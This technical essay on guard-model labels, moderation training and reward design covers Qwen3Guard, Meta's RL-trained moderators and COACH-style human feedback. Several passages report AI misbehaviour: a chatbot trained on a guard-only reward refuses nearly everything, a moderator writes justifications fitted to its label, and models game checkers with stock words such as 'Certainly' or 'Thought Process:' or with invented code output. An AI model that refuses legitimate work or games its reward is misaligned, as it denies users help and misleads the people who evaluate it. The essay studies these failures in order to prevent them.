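*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly tests that idea. The researchers collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from existing benchmarks. A language model proposed one of five severity levels for each item, from benign to extreme, and human annotators checked and corrected its labels. The researchers then scored guard models under three sets of rules. The strictest set accepts only benign items, the middle set also accepts low-risk ones, and the loosest accepts moderate-risk ones too.

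The table shows F1 for the 8B version of Qwen3Guard. For the last column, Ding and colleagues ignored the "controversial" label and compared only the model's scores for "safe" and "unsafe", with a cut-off chosen on separate data for each set of rules. The "flag everything" column gives the F1 of a guard that calls every item unsafe.

| Items and rules | Flag everything | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe | Adjusted cut-off |
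|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, strictest | 66.7 | 82.6 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Prompts, middle | 54.5 | 71.4 | 64.7 | 75.2 |
| Prompts, loosest | 40.0 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Responses, strictest | 66.7 | 69.0 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Responses, middle | 54.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| Responses, loosest | 40.0 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 |

For prompts, the two readings work as Qwen intended. Each suits the rules at its own end of the scale and does badly at the other. Under the strictest rules, the loose reading scores below a guard that flags everything. The adjusted cut-off matched or slightly beat the better reading in all three cases, with the clearest gain under the middle rules, which neither reading fits. A movable cut-off therefore worked at least as well as the third label, but the model had learned from all three labels, and its scores for "safe" and "unsafe" may depend on that.

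Oddly, counting the responses that Qwen3Guard called controversial as safe gave the best score under all three sets of rules, including the strictest. Under the strictest rules, counting them as unsafe lowered F1 from 70.6. This means the annotators considered at most about 35% of the controversial responses in this sample to be anything other than benign.

Scores in different rows are hard to compare, because F1 tends to fall as unsafe items become rarer. Ding and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3Guard's score on prompts drops by about a fifth, from 83.0 under the strictest rules to 67.1 under the loosest. The score for flagging everything drops by two fifths, even though a guard that does this makes the same decisions under both sets of rules.

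Ding and colleagues' own guard model outputs a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of a label, and a company chooses the cut-off. With cut-offs chosen on separate data, it scored 84.0 on prompts under the strictest rules, 83.1 under the middle rules and 78.3 under the loosest. The large improvement under the loosest rules suggests that detailed information about severity is useful. But the model learned from essentially the same severity definitions that the annotators applied, which gave it an advantage over Qwen3Guard.

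Other evaluations confirm that the better reading depends on the benchmark. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a competing guard model from Alibaba, includes results on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic text. The 8B Qwen3Guard scored 84.8 on RTP-LX prompts with the strict reading and 48.9 with the loose one. On responses, the loose reading did better, scoring 87.1 against 78.9 for the strict one. A company might therefore need one reading for user prompts and another for chatbot responses.

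Averages over many benchmarks are weak evidence of which reading is better in general, because they depend on how many strict and permissive datasets a researcher includes. The loose reading was 0.4 points ahead over the ten sets of prompts in the Alibaba report, 4.3 points ahead over the five sets that Ding and colleagues used, and half a point behind in Qwen's own test of the 4B model.

NVIDIA's two models show the same pattern. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both on prompts about finance, medicine and law, some of which hide a harmful request in technical language. The defensive model scored 82.9 and the permissive one 70.5. On OpenAI's set, the permissive model scored higher, 74.7 to 67.5. Their averages over six public sets of prompts were nearly equal, at 75.5 and 75.1.

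When the Alibaba team relabelled data from many sources under a single standard, some items switched between safe and unsafe. The team removed a portion of these items, about 10% of the data, to give its model a more consistent signal. Qwen would probably have called many of them controversial, and removing them leaves fewer disputed cases in the training data. The Alibaba model also accepts written instructions that add a category of harm or change the scope of an existing one. These instructions can specify which borderline content to block, whereas strict mode blocks all of it.

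The reading also changes how dangerous a chatbot appears. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) sent 8,270 harmful prompts, each in six varieties of Arabic, to three Arabic language models and used Qwen3Guard to label each model's 49,620 responses.

| Model | Unsafe responses only | Unsafe and controversial |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Fanar 2 | 4.2% | 9.2% |
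| Karnak 1 | 9.1% | 19.8% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but each model's failure rate is at least twice as high in the second. A developer could quote the lower rate and a critic the higher one for the same responses, so papers that use such a guard as a judge should report both.

Abdelnasser and colleagues also had two experts label 1,440 responses as safe or unsafe, with a third person settling disagreements. The two experts agreed on 85.8% of responses (kappa 0.71). Under the strict reading, Qwen3Guard matched 84.7% of the final labels, compared with 65.3% and 59.0% for the other two guard models tested. This supports the strict reading for Arabic responses to harmful prompts, but without the equivalent figure for the loose reading, it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the controversial label. The sample also included extra responses that at least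 one guard had flagged, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic.

### Rewarding only "safe"

Qwen also used its guard's labels as a reward for training a chatbot, Qwen3-4B. (Training the moderator itself by reinforcement is a separate technique.) Qwen3-4B can write out its reasoning before it answers, which Qwen calls thinking mode, or answer directly. The first reward depended on nothing but the guard:

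r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard labels both t and y safe, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the prompt, t the reasoning and y the answer.

The second reward also used W(x, y), a score for helpfulness from a separate reward model called WorldPM:

- r(x, t, y) = min(−10, W(x, y)) if t or y is unsafe
- r(x, t, y) = min(−5, W(x, y)) if y is a refusal
- r(x, t, y) = W(x, y) otherwise

Because the formula takes a minimum, an unsafe answer can't score above −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can't score above −5. Qwen doesn't specify whether a controversial answer counts as unsafe here. If it doesn't count as unsafe, the second reward switches from the strict reading to the loose one, and a controversial answer can receive its full helpfulness score.

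For training, Qwen used harmful prompts from a public collection, including some written to get around safety training. It generated eight responses to each prompt and dropped prompts where all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe, since those would teach the model little. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Qwen measured safety with WildGuard and a much larger Qwen model, to avoid judging the chatbot with the guard used to train it. WildGuard also identified refusals.

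| Mode and reward | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by the larger Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Direct, guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Direct, with helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| Thinking, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| Thinking, guard only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Thinking, with helpfulness | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

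With the guard-only reward, the chatbot became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Many of those refusals were reasonable, since over 90% of the test prompts were harmful. But if the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole test set, the chatbot answered only about 75 of the 2,210 prompts. Even if all 75 were benign, it refused about 135 of the 210 benign prompts, or 64%.

The failure follows from how the reward is calculated. If an attempt at a useful answer has a probability q of getting a label other than "safe", its average reward is 1 − q, while a plain refusal is almost certain to get 1. Refusing therefore scores at least as well as answering on every prompt, and better whenever an answer might not be labelled safe. Giving controversial answers 0.5 or even 1 would make attempts less risky, but they still could not score higher than a refusal. Good answers and refusals were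 both labelled "safe", and the reward included nothing else to distinguish them.

Qwen's choice of prompts made this worse. The training set contained no benign prompts, so refusing was never clearly wrong. Once the chatbot refuses a prompt every time, all its responses get the same reward of 1, and learning on that prompt stops.

The second reward gives a refusal −5. Suppose a safe, useful answer has a helpfulness score of 2, and let q be the probability that an answer is unsafe. Answering then averages 2(1 − q) − 10q, so the chatbot does better by answering than by refusing as long as q is below 7/12, or about 58%. In Qwen's experiment, training with this reward kept most of the gain in safety and brought refusals below their original level.

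In direct mode, WildGuard rated 1.9% of responses unsafe, while the larger Qwen model rated 13.5% unsafe. The two judges had agreed almost completely about the chatbot that refused everything, because refusals are much easier to judge than responses that discuss a dangerous topic without quite helping. The larger model had also rated more responses unsafe before training, so the gap doesn't prove that the chatbot learned to exploit the guard. But the gap does suggest that WildGuard's 98.1% safety rate is optimistic.

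A low refusal rate isn't always desirable either. The test prompts were mostly harmful, so a 5.3% refusal rate means the chatbot nearly always wrote something else, such as a warning or a harmless alternative. Some companies would prefer a plain refusal when a user asks for help building a weapon, but this reward penalises refusals.

The penalty also works only if the guard recognises refusals. On two English benchmarks, the 4B guard detected them with F1 scores of 94.6 and 90.2. Abdelnasser and colleagues found that the 8B version matched human judgements about refusals on only 72.6% of their Arabic responses. If a guard misses evasive answers, a chatbot trained on its labels could learn to give them without penalty, though the helpfulness score would still discourage this.

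Adding helpfulness to the reward raised the chatbot's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, from 13.7% to 16.6% in thinking mode. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, a larger drop than the guard-only reward caused. Qwen says the model kept its general abilities, which fits most of the other results better than the GPQA score.

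## Meta's moderation models trained by reinforcement learning

Meta has used reinforcement learning to train the moderation model itself, with labels from human experts as the main reward, whereas Qwen used a guard model's labels to reward a chatbot. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe Meta's method in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* and test it on three tasks built from Meta's production data.

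Experts labeled each item as either violating the moderation rules or not, with no middle label for borderline cases. The same training loop would also run on three labels, though, and labeling errors would affect it in much the same way.

### Why expert labels are scarce

Meta's rule writers first label a few hundred representative examples, which set the standard. They then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. These labels often need several rounds of review and correction, each adding several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold.

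This process should reduce disagreement caused by vague rules, because reviewers learn the rules from the people who wrote them. But if the rule writers misjudge one kind of post in the first few hundred examples, they pass the mistake on to every reviewer they train, and high agreement among those reviewers would not reveal it.

### The training loop

Training repeats five steps:

1. The model receives instructions, the moderation rules and an item, which can include images and details of the account.
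2. It reasons through the rules one at a time and gives a verdict. It does this several times for each item.
3. A program compares each verdict with the expert's label and gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that item.
5. It makes responses that scored above the average more likely, and the rest less likely.

The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns each reward R into an advantage, which sets the direction and size of the update:

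A = (R − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

If six of eight verdicts match the label, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each match gets an advantage of 0.58 and each miss −1.73. If all eight match or all eight miss, every advantage is zero and the item contributes nothing to training. Meta left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model because its moderation models did better without it.

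### What went wrong, and what helped

The reward depended only on the verdict, so the model could skip the reasoning without lowering its reward. During training, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

Shorter explanations also lowered the model's measured rate of factual errors, but mostly because they contained fewer statements that could be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the model increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label. Models that went straight into reinforcement learning drifted from their instructions, while those first trained on labelled examples kept to the format but more often gave plausible explanations with no basis in the moderation rules.

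To fix this, Meta added three rewards to the one for matching the label. The first is for correct formatting, the second favours explanations of a target length, and the third scores the reasoning against a rubric, a list of specific checks that another language model or a person applies. All four rewards have equal weight. The table shows F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, for two models on the first task.

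| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label match and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| With length added | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With length and rubric added | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The rubric helped both models, but the length reward helped only one. The confidence intervals are wide. For Qwen3 8B, for example, they run from 0.41 to 0.58 in the first row and from 0.51 to 0.71 in the last.

Equal weights also mean that a wrong verdict with tidy, well-argued reasoning can score up to 0.75, while a correct verdict with almost no reasoning scores about 0.5. The rubric judge therefore has to detect when reasoning that looks good leads to a wrong verdict.

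The model was also overconfident. By the time it gives its verdict, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, so the probability it assigns to "violation" is close to 0 or 1. This leaves a platform little room to choose a stricter or more lenient cut-off. Averaging the probability over several separate attempts helped, but going beyond four added little. On the third task, Meta also had the model give a first verdict, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then give a final verdict. With the cut-off set so that 90% of flagged items were real violations, the share of violations caught rose from 5% to 59%.

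Training was also unstable when each update drew on too little data. On the first task, the same measure rose from 18% to 81% when Meta increased the effective batch size from 128 to 1,024. It also rose from 17% with eight attempts per item to 65% with 64, but fell to 55% with 128.

### Results against supervised training and people

Models trained only by reinforcement learning, on 661, 836 and 200 examples for the three tasks, often matched or beat models given supervised training on tens of thousands of labels. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training on thousands of labels typically raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. The gain shrank as the supervised dataset grew.

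Before reinforcement learning, the model could already reach many of the right answers, and much of the improvement came from giving them more consistently. On the second task, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a single verdict from 72% to 82%. With 32 attempts per item, the share of items on which at least half the verdicts were right rose only from 77% to 83%.

Meta also tested which examples were worth training on. It had a model judge 677 items six times each and found 61 on which the verdicts conflicted. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, against 0.87 for all 677. Finding conflicting verdicts doesn't require labels, so a team could save a great deal of expert time by running the model first and sending experts only the items with conflicting verdicts. It would then miss items on which the model is consistently wrong.

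When Liu and colleagues removed only the items the model always got wrong, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86, which doesn't support their conclusion that removing such items improves training.

The paper describes its method as able to surpass average human performance and approach expert accuracy, but gives no figures for either comparison. Meta has since published some results for deployed systems, without linking them to the paper's models. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Its system for adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

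The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that language models took over about half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. Employees disagree about how well the models work. Some told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

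Both accounts could be true, because a model can make fewer errors on average but more errors in one language or on one kind of post. The Decoder also reports that Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so any habit those reviewers share can become part of the reward.

### The same number of errors, with different results

Imagine 1,000 labelled comments, of which 200 are rude exchanges between users. In 150 of those, friends are teasing each other, which the rules allow. The other 50 are real attacks. Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, in one of two ways:

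- **Random errors:** raters slip on 10% of comments of every kind.
- **Errors on one type:** raters label everything else correctly, but call 100 of the 150 teasing comments violations because they can't see the thread.

The model gets 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, and it can't tell which of the teasing comments the raters got wrong.

| | Random errors | Errors on one type |
|---|---|---|
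| Wrong labels | 100 | 100 |
| Average reward for calling teasing acceptable | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Average reward for calling teasing a violation | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Teasing comments flagged after training | 0 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Verdicts that match the labels | 90% | 95% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 100% | 85% |

If rater errors are random, the correct verdict still gets a higher reward on every kind of comment, so training still improves the model, but with a weaker signal. If the errors are concentrated on teasing, the wrong verdict gets a higher reward there, and the model learns to flag all teasing, including the 50 comments that raters labelled correctly. It then gives more wrong verdicts than the raters did. Yet on a test with the same kind of labels, it matches 95% of them and looks better than the model trained with random errors.

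A match-or-miss reward trains the model to always give the label that most raters chose. With 100 of the 150 teasing comments mislabelled, the model does best by answering "violation" every time, which may add to the overconfidence that Meta observed. If raters had mislabelled only 60, "acceptable" would have earned 0.60 on average, and training would have removed the bias. A classifier trained with the usual log loss would instead give teasing comments a 67% probability of violation, and a platform could avoid flagging them by using a cut-off of 70%.

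Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give the general rule for random errors. Let the false negative rate be how often a correct response goes unrewarded, and the false positive rate how often a wrong one earns the reward. Learning then depends on

J = 1 − false negative rate − false positive rate

The model improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. In the analysis, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J stays above zero. Experiments with a small model writing Python code showed the same change of direction at J = 0.

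Over all 1,000 comments, both examples have an error rate of 10% and a J of 0.8. But when all the errors are on teasing, J is −0.33 for teasing and 1 for everything else, which the overall error rate doesn't show.

The random example also assumes that the model learns general patterns. Meta used as few as 61 training items, and a model trained repeatedly on so few might memorise some of the wrong labels.

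### Experiments on label error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, and concludes that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, just as a wrong two-way label reverses the reward for a comment. One model's final score fell only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but another model collapsed at an error rate of 30%, so tolerance for random errors varies a lot.

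In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that real errors are rarely random. They trained a model on answer keys that contained its own earlier mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. These errors were easy to learn because the model already tended to make them. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 examples of turning questions into database queries, 62% of which had contained human errors. Models trained on the corrected set were 5.7% to 12.1% more accurate.

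The closest equivalent in moderation is a model that already has the same bias as the raters, for instance against a dialect, so their labels match the judgments it would have made anyway.

A different danger is that a model can trigger grading errors by how it writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Few answers contained the word at the start of training, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict these failures.

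A moderation model's wording can't change an expert's label, but it might influence the language model that scores its reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:" because an AI judge accepted it. Meta added its rubric reward to stop one kind of cheating, but the reward could allow another, so people need to check it regularly.

### Finding the wrong labels

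If errors are random and a team knows their rate, it can correct the reward. With 10% of labels flipped, the corrected reward is (R − 0.1)/0.8. This correction doesn't help with the teasing comments, where the average reward becomes 0.71 for "violation" and 0.29 for "acceptable", so the wrong verdict still earns more. Zhu and Kang found that a correction of this kind failed on their data even with the true error rate.

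Items that a model always gets wrong are a good place to look for random label errors. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong at random, and that a model's verdicts are all correct on 80% of items, all incorrect on 10% and mixed on the rest. Every verdict will then disagree with the label on 17% of items, and almost half of those (8 of the 17 percentage points) will have wrong labels. Meta's filter drops such items. *BLM-Guard* (2026), which trains a moderation model for video advertisements, instead collects them as hard examples. An expert should check the labels before a team drops such items or uses them as hard examples.

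This check misses any bias that the model shares with the labels, because the model's verdicts match the wrong labels and the items look easy. To find such a bias, a team needs to have people who know the context relabel a sample from each language, dialect and type of comment.

Unclear rules take less work to find. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword a set of moderation rules without changing their meaning, then used AI-made labels to show where the rules needed clearer wording. This method can find ambiguous sentences, but it can't show that a clearly worded rule is unfair.

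### Rewards for near misses

With three labels, a team also has to decide whether to give partial reward for a label one step from the right one. A match-or-miss reward gives 1 for the right label and 0 for either wrong one. A reward graded by distance could give 1 for the right label, 0.5 for a label one step away and 0 for the opposite label.

The table shows which verdict earns the most on average, given how likely the model thinks each label is.

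| Chance of good, neutral, bad | Best verdict, match-or-miss | Best verdict, graded |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | good (0.70) | good (0.80) |
| 48%, 10%, 42% | good (0.48) | neutral (0.55) |
| 20%, 35%, 45% | bad (0.45) | neutral (0.68) |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | bad (0.60) | bad (0.75) |

Under the graded reward, "neutral" is the best verdict whenever neither "good" nor "bad" has a chance above 50%. In the second row, the model would label a comment neutral despite giving that label a 90% chance of being wrong. "Neutral" then marks the model's uncertainty, whatever the experts meant by it. That may be acceptable if the platform sends neutral comments to a human reviewer, but if it leaves them up, comments that might be threats stay up too.

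This incentive depends on the size of the credit. If a near miss earns c, "good" has a higher expected reward than "neutral" when its probability is above c + n(1 − 2c), where n is the probability of neutral. In the second row, that threshold falls from 50% at c = 0.5 to 34% at c = 0.3, so with the smaller credit the model would go back to saying "good".

A graded reward has an advantage early in training, similar to that of the three-valued reward Wei and colleagues tested. If the label is "bad" and the model answers only "good" or "neutral", the graded reward still moves it towards "neutral", the closer answer.

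However, GRPO can cancel the effect of partial credit. Suppose the label is "bad" and four of the model's eight verdicts are correct. If the other four are "neutral", the rewards are 1 and 0.5. If they are "good", the rewards are 1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases, so training discourages "neutral" as strongly as "good". A verdict's distance from the label affects the relative size of the updates only when all three verdicts appear in the group.

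Some newer methods are designed to ignore the distances between rewards. *GOPO* (2026) ranks the responses in each group and spaces their advantages evenly from 2 to −2. With only three possible rewards, many responses would tie, so how the method handles ties would matter a great deal. *ODRPO* (2026) also avoids assuming equal steps between reward levels, and reports relative gains of 1.23% to 2.47% over GRPO on general language tasks.

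A team can also keep doubt out of the middle label by having the model give its most likely verdict and, separately, its confidence c that the verdict is right. The verdict scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the reward is that score minus a weight w times the squared difference between c and the score. The squared difference, called a Brier score, is lowest on average when c equals the real chance that the verdict is right.

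The weight w on the confidence term must be below 1. If a verdict has probability p of being right and the model reports its confidence honestly, the average reward is p − w·p(1 − p). With w = 3, a verdict with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.25, while one with a 10% chance earns −0.17, so the model would do better by choosing a label it believes is wrong and reporting low confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that learn to decline too often, likewise requires correctness to carry more weight than the confidence term. With w = 0.5, the most likely label always has the highest average reward. A platform can then send low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer without changing what "neutral" means under its rules.

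## The virtual dog experiment: feedback that depends on past behaviour

Meta's reward compares each verdict with an expert's label, which stays the same however much the model improves. People who grade a system while it learns may change their standard. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people tended to reward a step by a virtual dog if the dog had behaved badly before, and to punish the same step if the dog had behaved better.

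### One step, three histories

Online workers had to train the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green, alright dogs took a needlessly long route around it, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the worker set a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Negative values were punishments, such as a mild electric shock, positive values were rewards, such as treats, and 0 meant "do nothing".

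Each worker watched three runs, which the researchers had programmed in advance. In the first two, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the long way round. The table shows the feedback for the first step of that third run.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

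Feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from feedback in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The gap between the bad and alright groups was large, at 28 points or about 1.2 standard deviations. Fatigue can't explain this gap, because all the workers rated this step at the same point in the session.

So whether a label is positive or negative can depend on how the behaviour compares with what the rater expected. If a rater means "better than last time" and an engineer stores "good", the label will be misleading for training once the model has improved.

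### A fixed score or an advantage

Two training methods use such feedback differently. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats it as a fixed score for an action in a given situation. It trains a model to predict that score and then picks the action with the highest predicted score.

MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the model's usual behaviour:

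A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the model takes that action and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total reward expected if it behaves as usual from the start.

Suppose an AI moderator handles comments in which friends tease each other. Leaving such a comment up is right and worth 1, hiding it behind a warning is worth 0.5, and removing it is worth 0. If the moderator leaves up a share p of these comments and removes the rest, V is p.

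| Share left up | Advantage of leaving up | Advantage of hiding | Advantage of removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.8 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| 50% | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

A rater praises the right decision less as the moderator improves, because that decision becomes the usual one. A rater whose labels followed these numbers would also call hiding a comment good at first, then neutral, then bad.

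TAMER can unlearn correct behaviour when a trainer gives less praise over time. In one test, the trainer wanted a small wheeled robot to stay put whenever it saw a ball, and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer gave many quick rewards for staying near the ball, then taught the robot to move towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer gave it a single reward, and it moved forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate for staying, so TAMER lowered that estimate, which fell below the one for moving.

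COACH avoids this because any positive feedback makes the action more likely. Its basic update has the same form as REINFORCE, with the rater's feedback as the multiplier. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and only the three simpler ones with TAMER. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used methods that suited COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either method would work for ordinary users.

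The results of the dog experiment don't fit the advantage formula exactly either. Under the formula, a dog that always takes the long way round should get 0 for doing so again, but the workers gave it −18.3. The formula also predicts the harshest feedback when a dog takes the long way after behaving well, and the workers didn't follow that pattern. They seem to have judged the step partly by the dog's past behaviour and partly by the goal.

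Later evidence on praise also gives partial support. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, had 41 people train a dog that improved for four days and then performed perfectly for seven. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day but was still about 0.43 on the twelfth day, when the formula predicts almost none. Participants judged the dog's ability accurately (a correlation of 0.93 with the truth) but its improvement much less accurately (0.49).

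The choice of method therefore depends on how people give feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, showed that the original COACH can converge on poor behaviour because it does not account for how much less later rewards should count. They proved that a modified version converges whether the trainer gives immediate rewards, right-or-wrong signals or advantages. The proofs treat each kind of feedback separately and assume the trainer gives it consistently.

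### When old labels stay in the training data

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks. Feedback was −1, 0 or 1, where 0 meant that the trainer had given none. The system learned tasks in Minecraft in 10 to 15 minutes. To get more out of each label, it stored past feedback and trained on it repeatedly, even though the model had changed since the feedback was given.

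It corrected for this change by multiplying each stored update by

(probability of the action now)/(probability of the action when the rater saw it)

This ratio corrects for how often the model takes the action, but not for what the rater meant by the label. Suppose the AI moderator hid 5% of teasing comments when a rater labelled one of those decisions "good", and now hides 50%. The ratio is 10, so the old label counts ten times as much, although the rater might now label the same decision "bad".

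### Rewards for never finishing

A model that treats feedback as points to collect can also learn to avoid finishing a task. For example, a dog might earn +1, +1 and −1 on a three-step loop back to its starting point, and +5 for entering the house. Each lap earns 1 point, and the dog can always enter the house later, so it collects more the longer it stays outside. Researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle.

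Whether the loop beats the house depends on how much the dog values later rewards. If each step's delay reduces a reward by 10%, circling forever is worth

(1 + 0.9 − 0.81)/(1 − 0.729) = 4.0

and the dog should go in. If the reduction is 1%, circling is worth 34.

The numbers assigned to the labels also matter here. Coding good, neutral and bad as 1, 0.5 and 0 raises the total reward for a lap from 1 to 2, and even a lap of three neutral steps totals 1.5. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless on average when each output gets one label, but not when a model can collect more labels by taking more steps.

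People create such loops without noticing. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to rate separate moves by 24 virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Each move was rated from −1 to 1. The researchers added up each person's ratings for six moves that formed a loop. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. Seventeen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, which makes the loops worse.

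In their 2019 work, Ho and colleagues tested what happens when a learner can exploit this. In three experiments with 180 people each, participants trained learning algorithms with five buttons: shock, scold, do nothing, praise and biscuit. They could easily teach the whole task to algorithms that treated feedback as evidence of which action was correct. Algorithms that maximised total feedback learned to stay on the path, but often kept walking back and forth instead of entering the house. The researchers found little sign that participants reduced their praise in response. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a preschool child.

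An AI moderator that acts repeatedly in a discussion could enter such a loop. It might hide a comment (good), explain the rule (good), restore the comment by mistake (bad) and then hide it again. Rewarding only the final state of the discussion would remove the incentive to repeat these steps. A classifier that labels separate comments can't enter the loop, because its decision on one comment doesn't bring that comment back.

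### What silence can mean

In these experiments, "do nothing" was a deliberate choice on the scale. In ordinary use, people often give no label, and a missing label can be informative if the rater's habits are known. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built a method called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) on this idea in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*.

SABL assumes that a trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right and μ₋ after one that seems wrong. Silence therefore has these probabilities:

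- after a right action: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋
- after a wrong action: εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The table applies this to three hypothetical raters who each misjudge 5% of an AI moderator's decisions. The last two columns show the probability that a decision is right when the rater stays silent, for a moderator that is right half the time and for one that is right 95% of the time.

| Rater | μ₊ | μ₋ | Right after silence, from 50% | Right after silence, from 95% |
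|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 76% |
| praises and criticises | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 95% |
| mostly criticises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 99% |

Silence from someone who mostly praises is a warning, though even then a moderator with a good record is probably right.

Loftin and colleagues found that trainers vary widely in how they use praise and criticism. In two studies with volunteers, some from dog-training communities, trainers mostly praised in 125 of 227 sessions, praised and criticised in 93, mostly criticised in 6 and rarely responded in 3. Among paid online workers in three further studies, 86% of sessions had both praise and criticism, and the share was similar whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. In 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, the trainer changed style halfway, most often from mainly praising to doing both, so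 the meaning of even one person's silence can change during a session.

In that study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it. This version of SABL ignored silence, so its advantage came from treating feedback as evidence about the correct action. A second version, which also used silence and estimated each trainer's habits during training, learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than the first.

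The trainers in Loftin and colleagues' experiment were watching every action, so giving no feedback was at least partly a choice. A moderator who skips a decision may never have seen it, and a chatbot user who doesn't click a rating may never have seen the response. A platform should record whether a rater opened an item before it interprets missing feedback.

### Do people grade language models the same way?

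The dog experiment used a tiny task, three short runs and a continuous slider. If workers had been given only three buttons, they might have chosen neutral in many of the cases where they gave mild ratings on the slider. The researchers also told workers how good the dog was, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that description from the effect of watching the dog.

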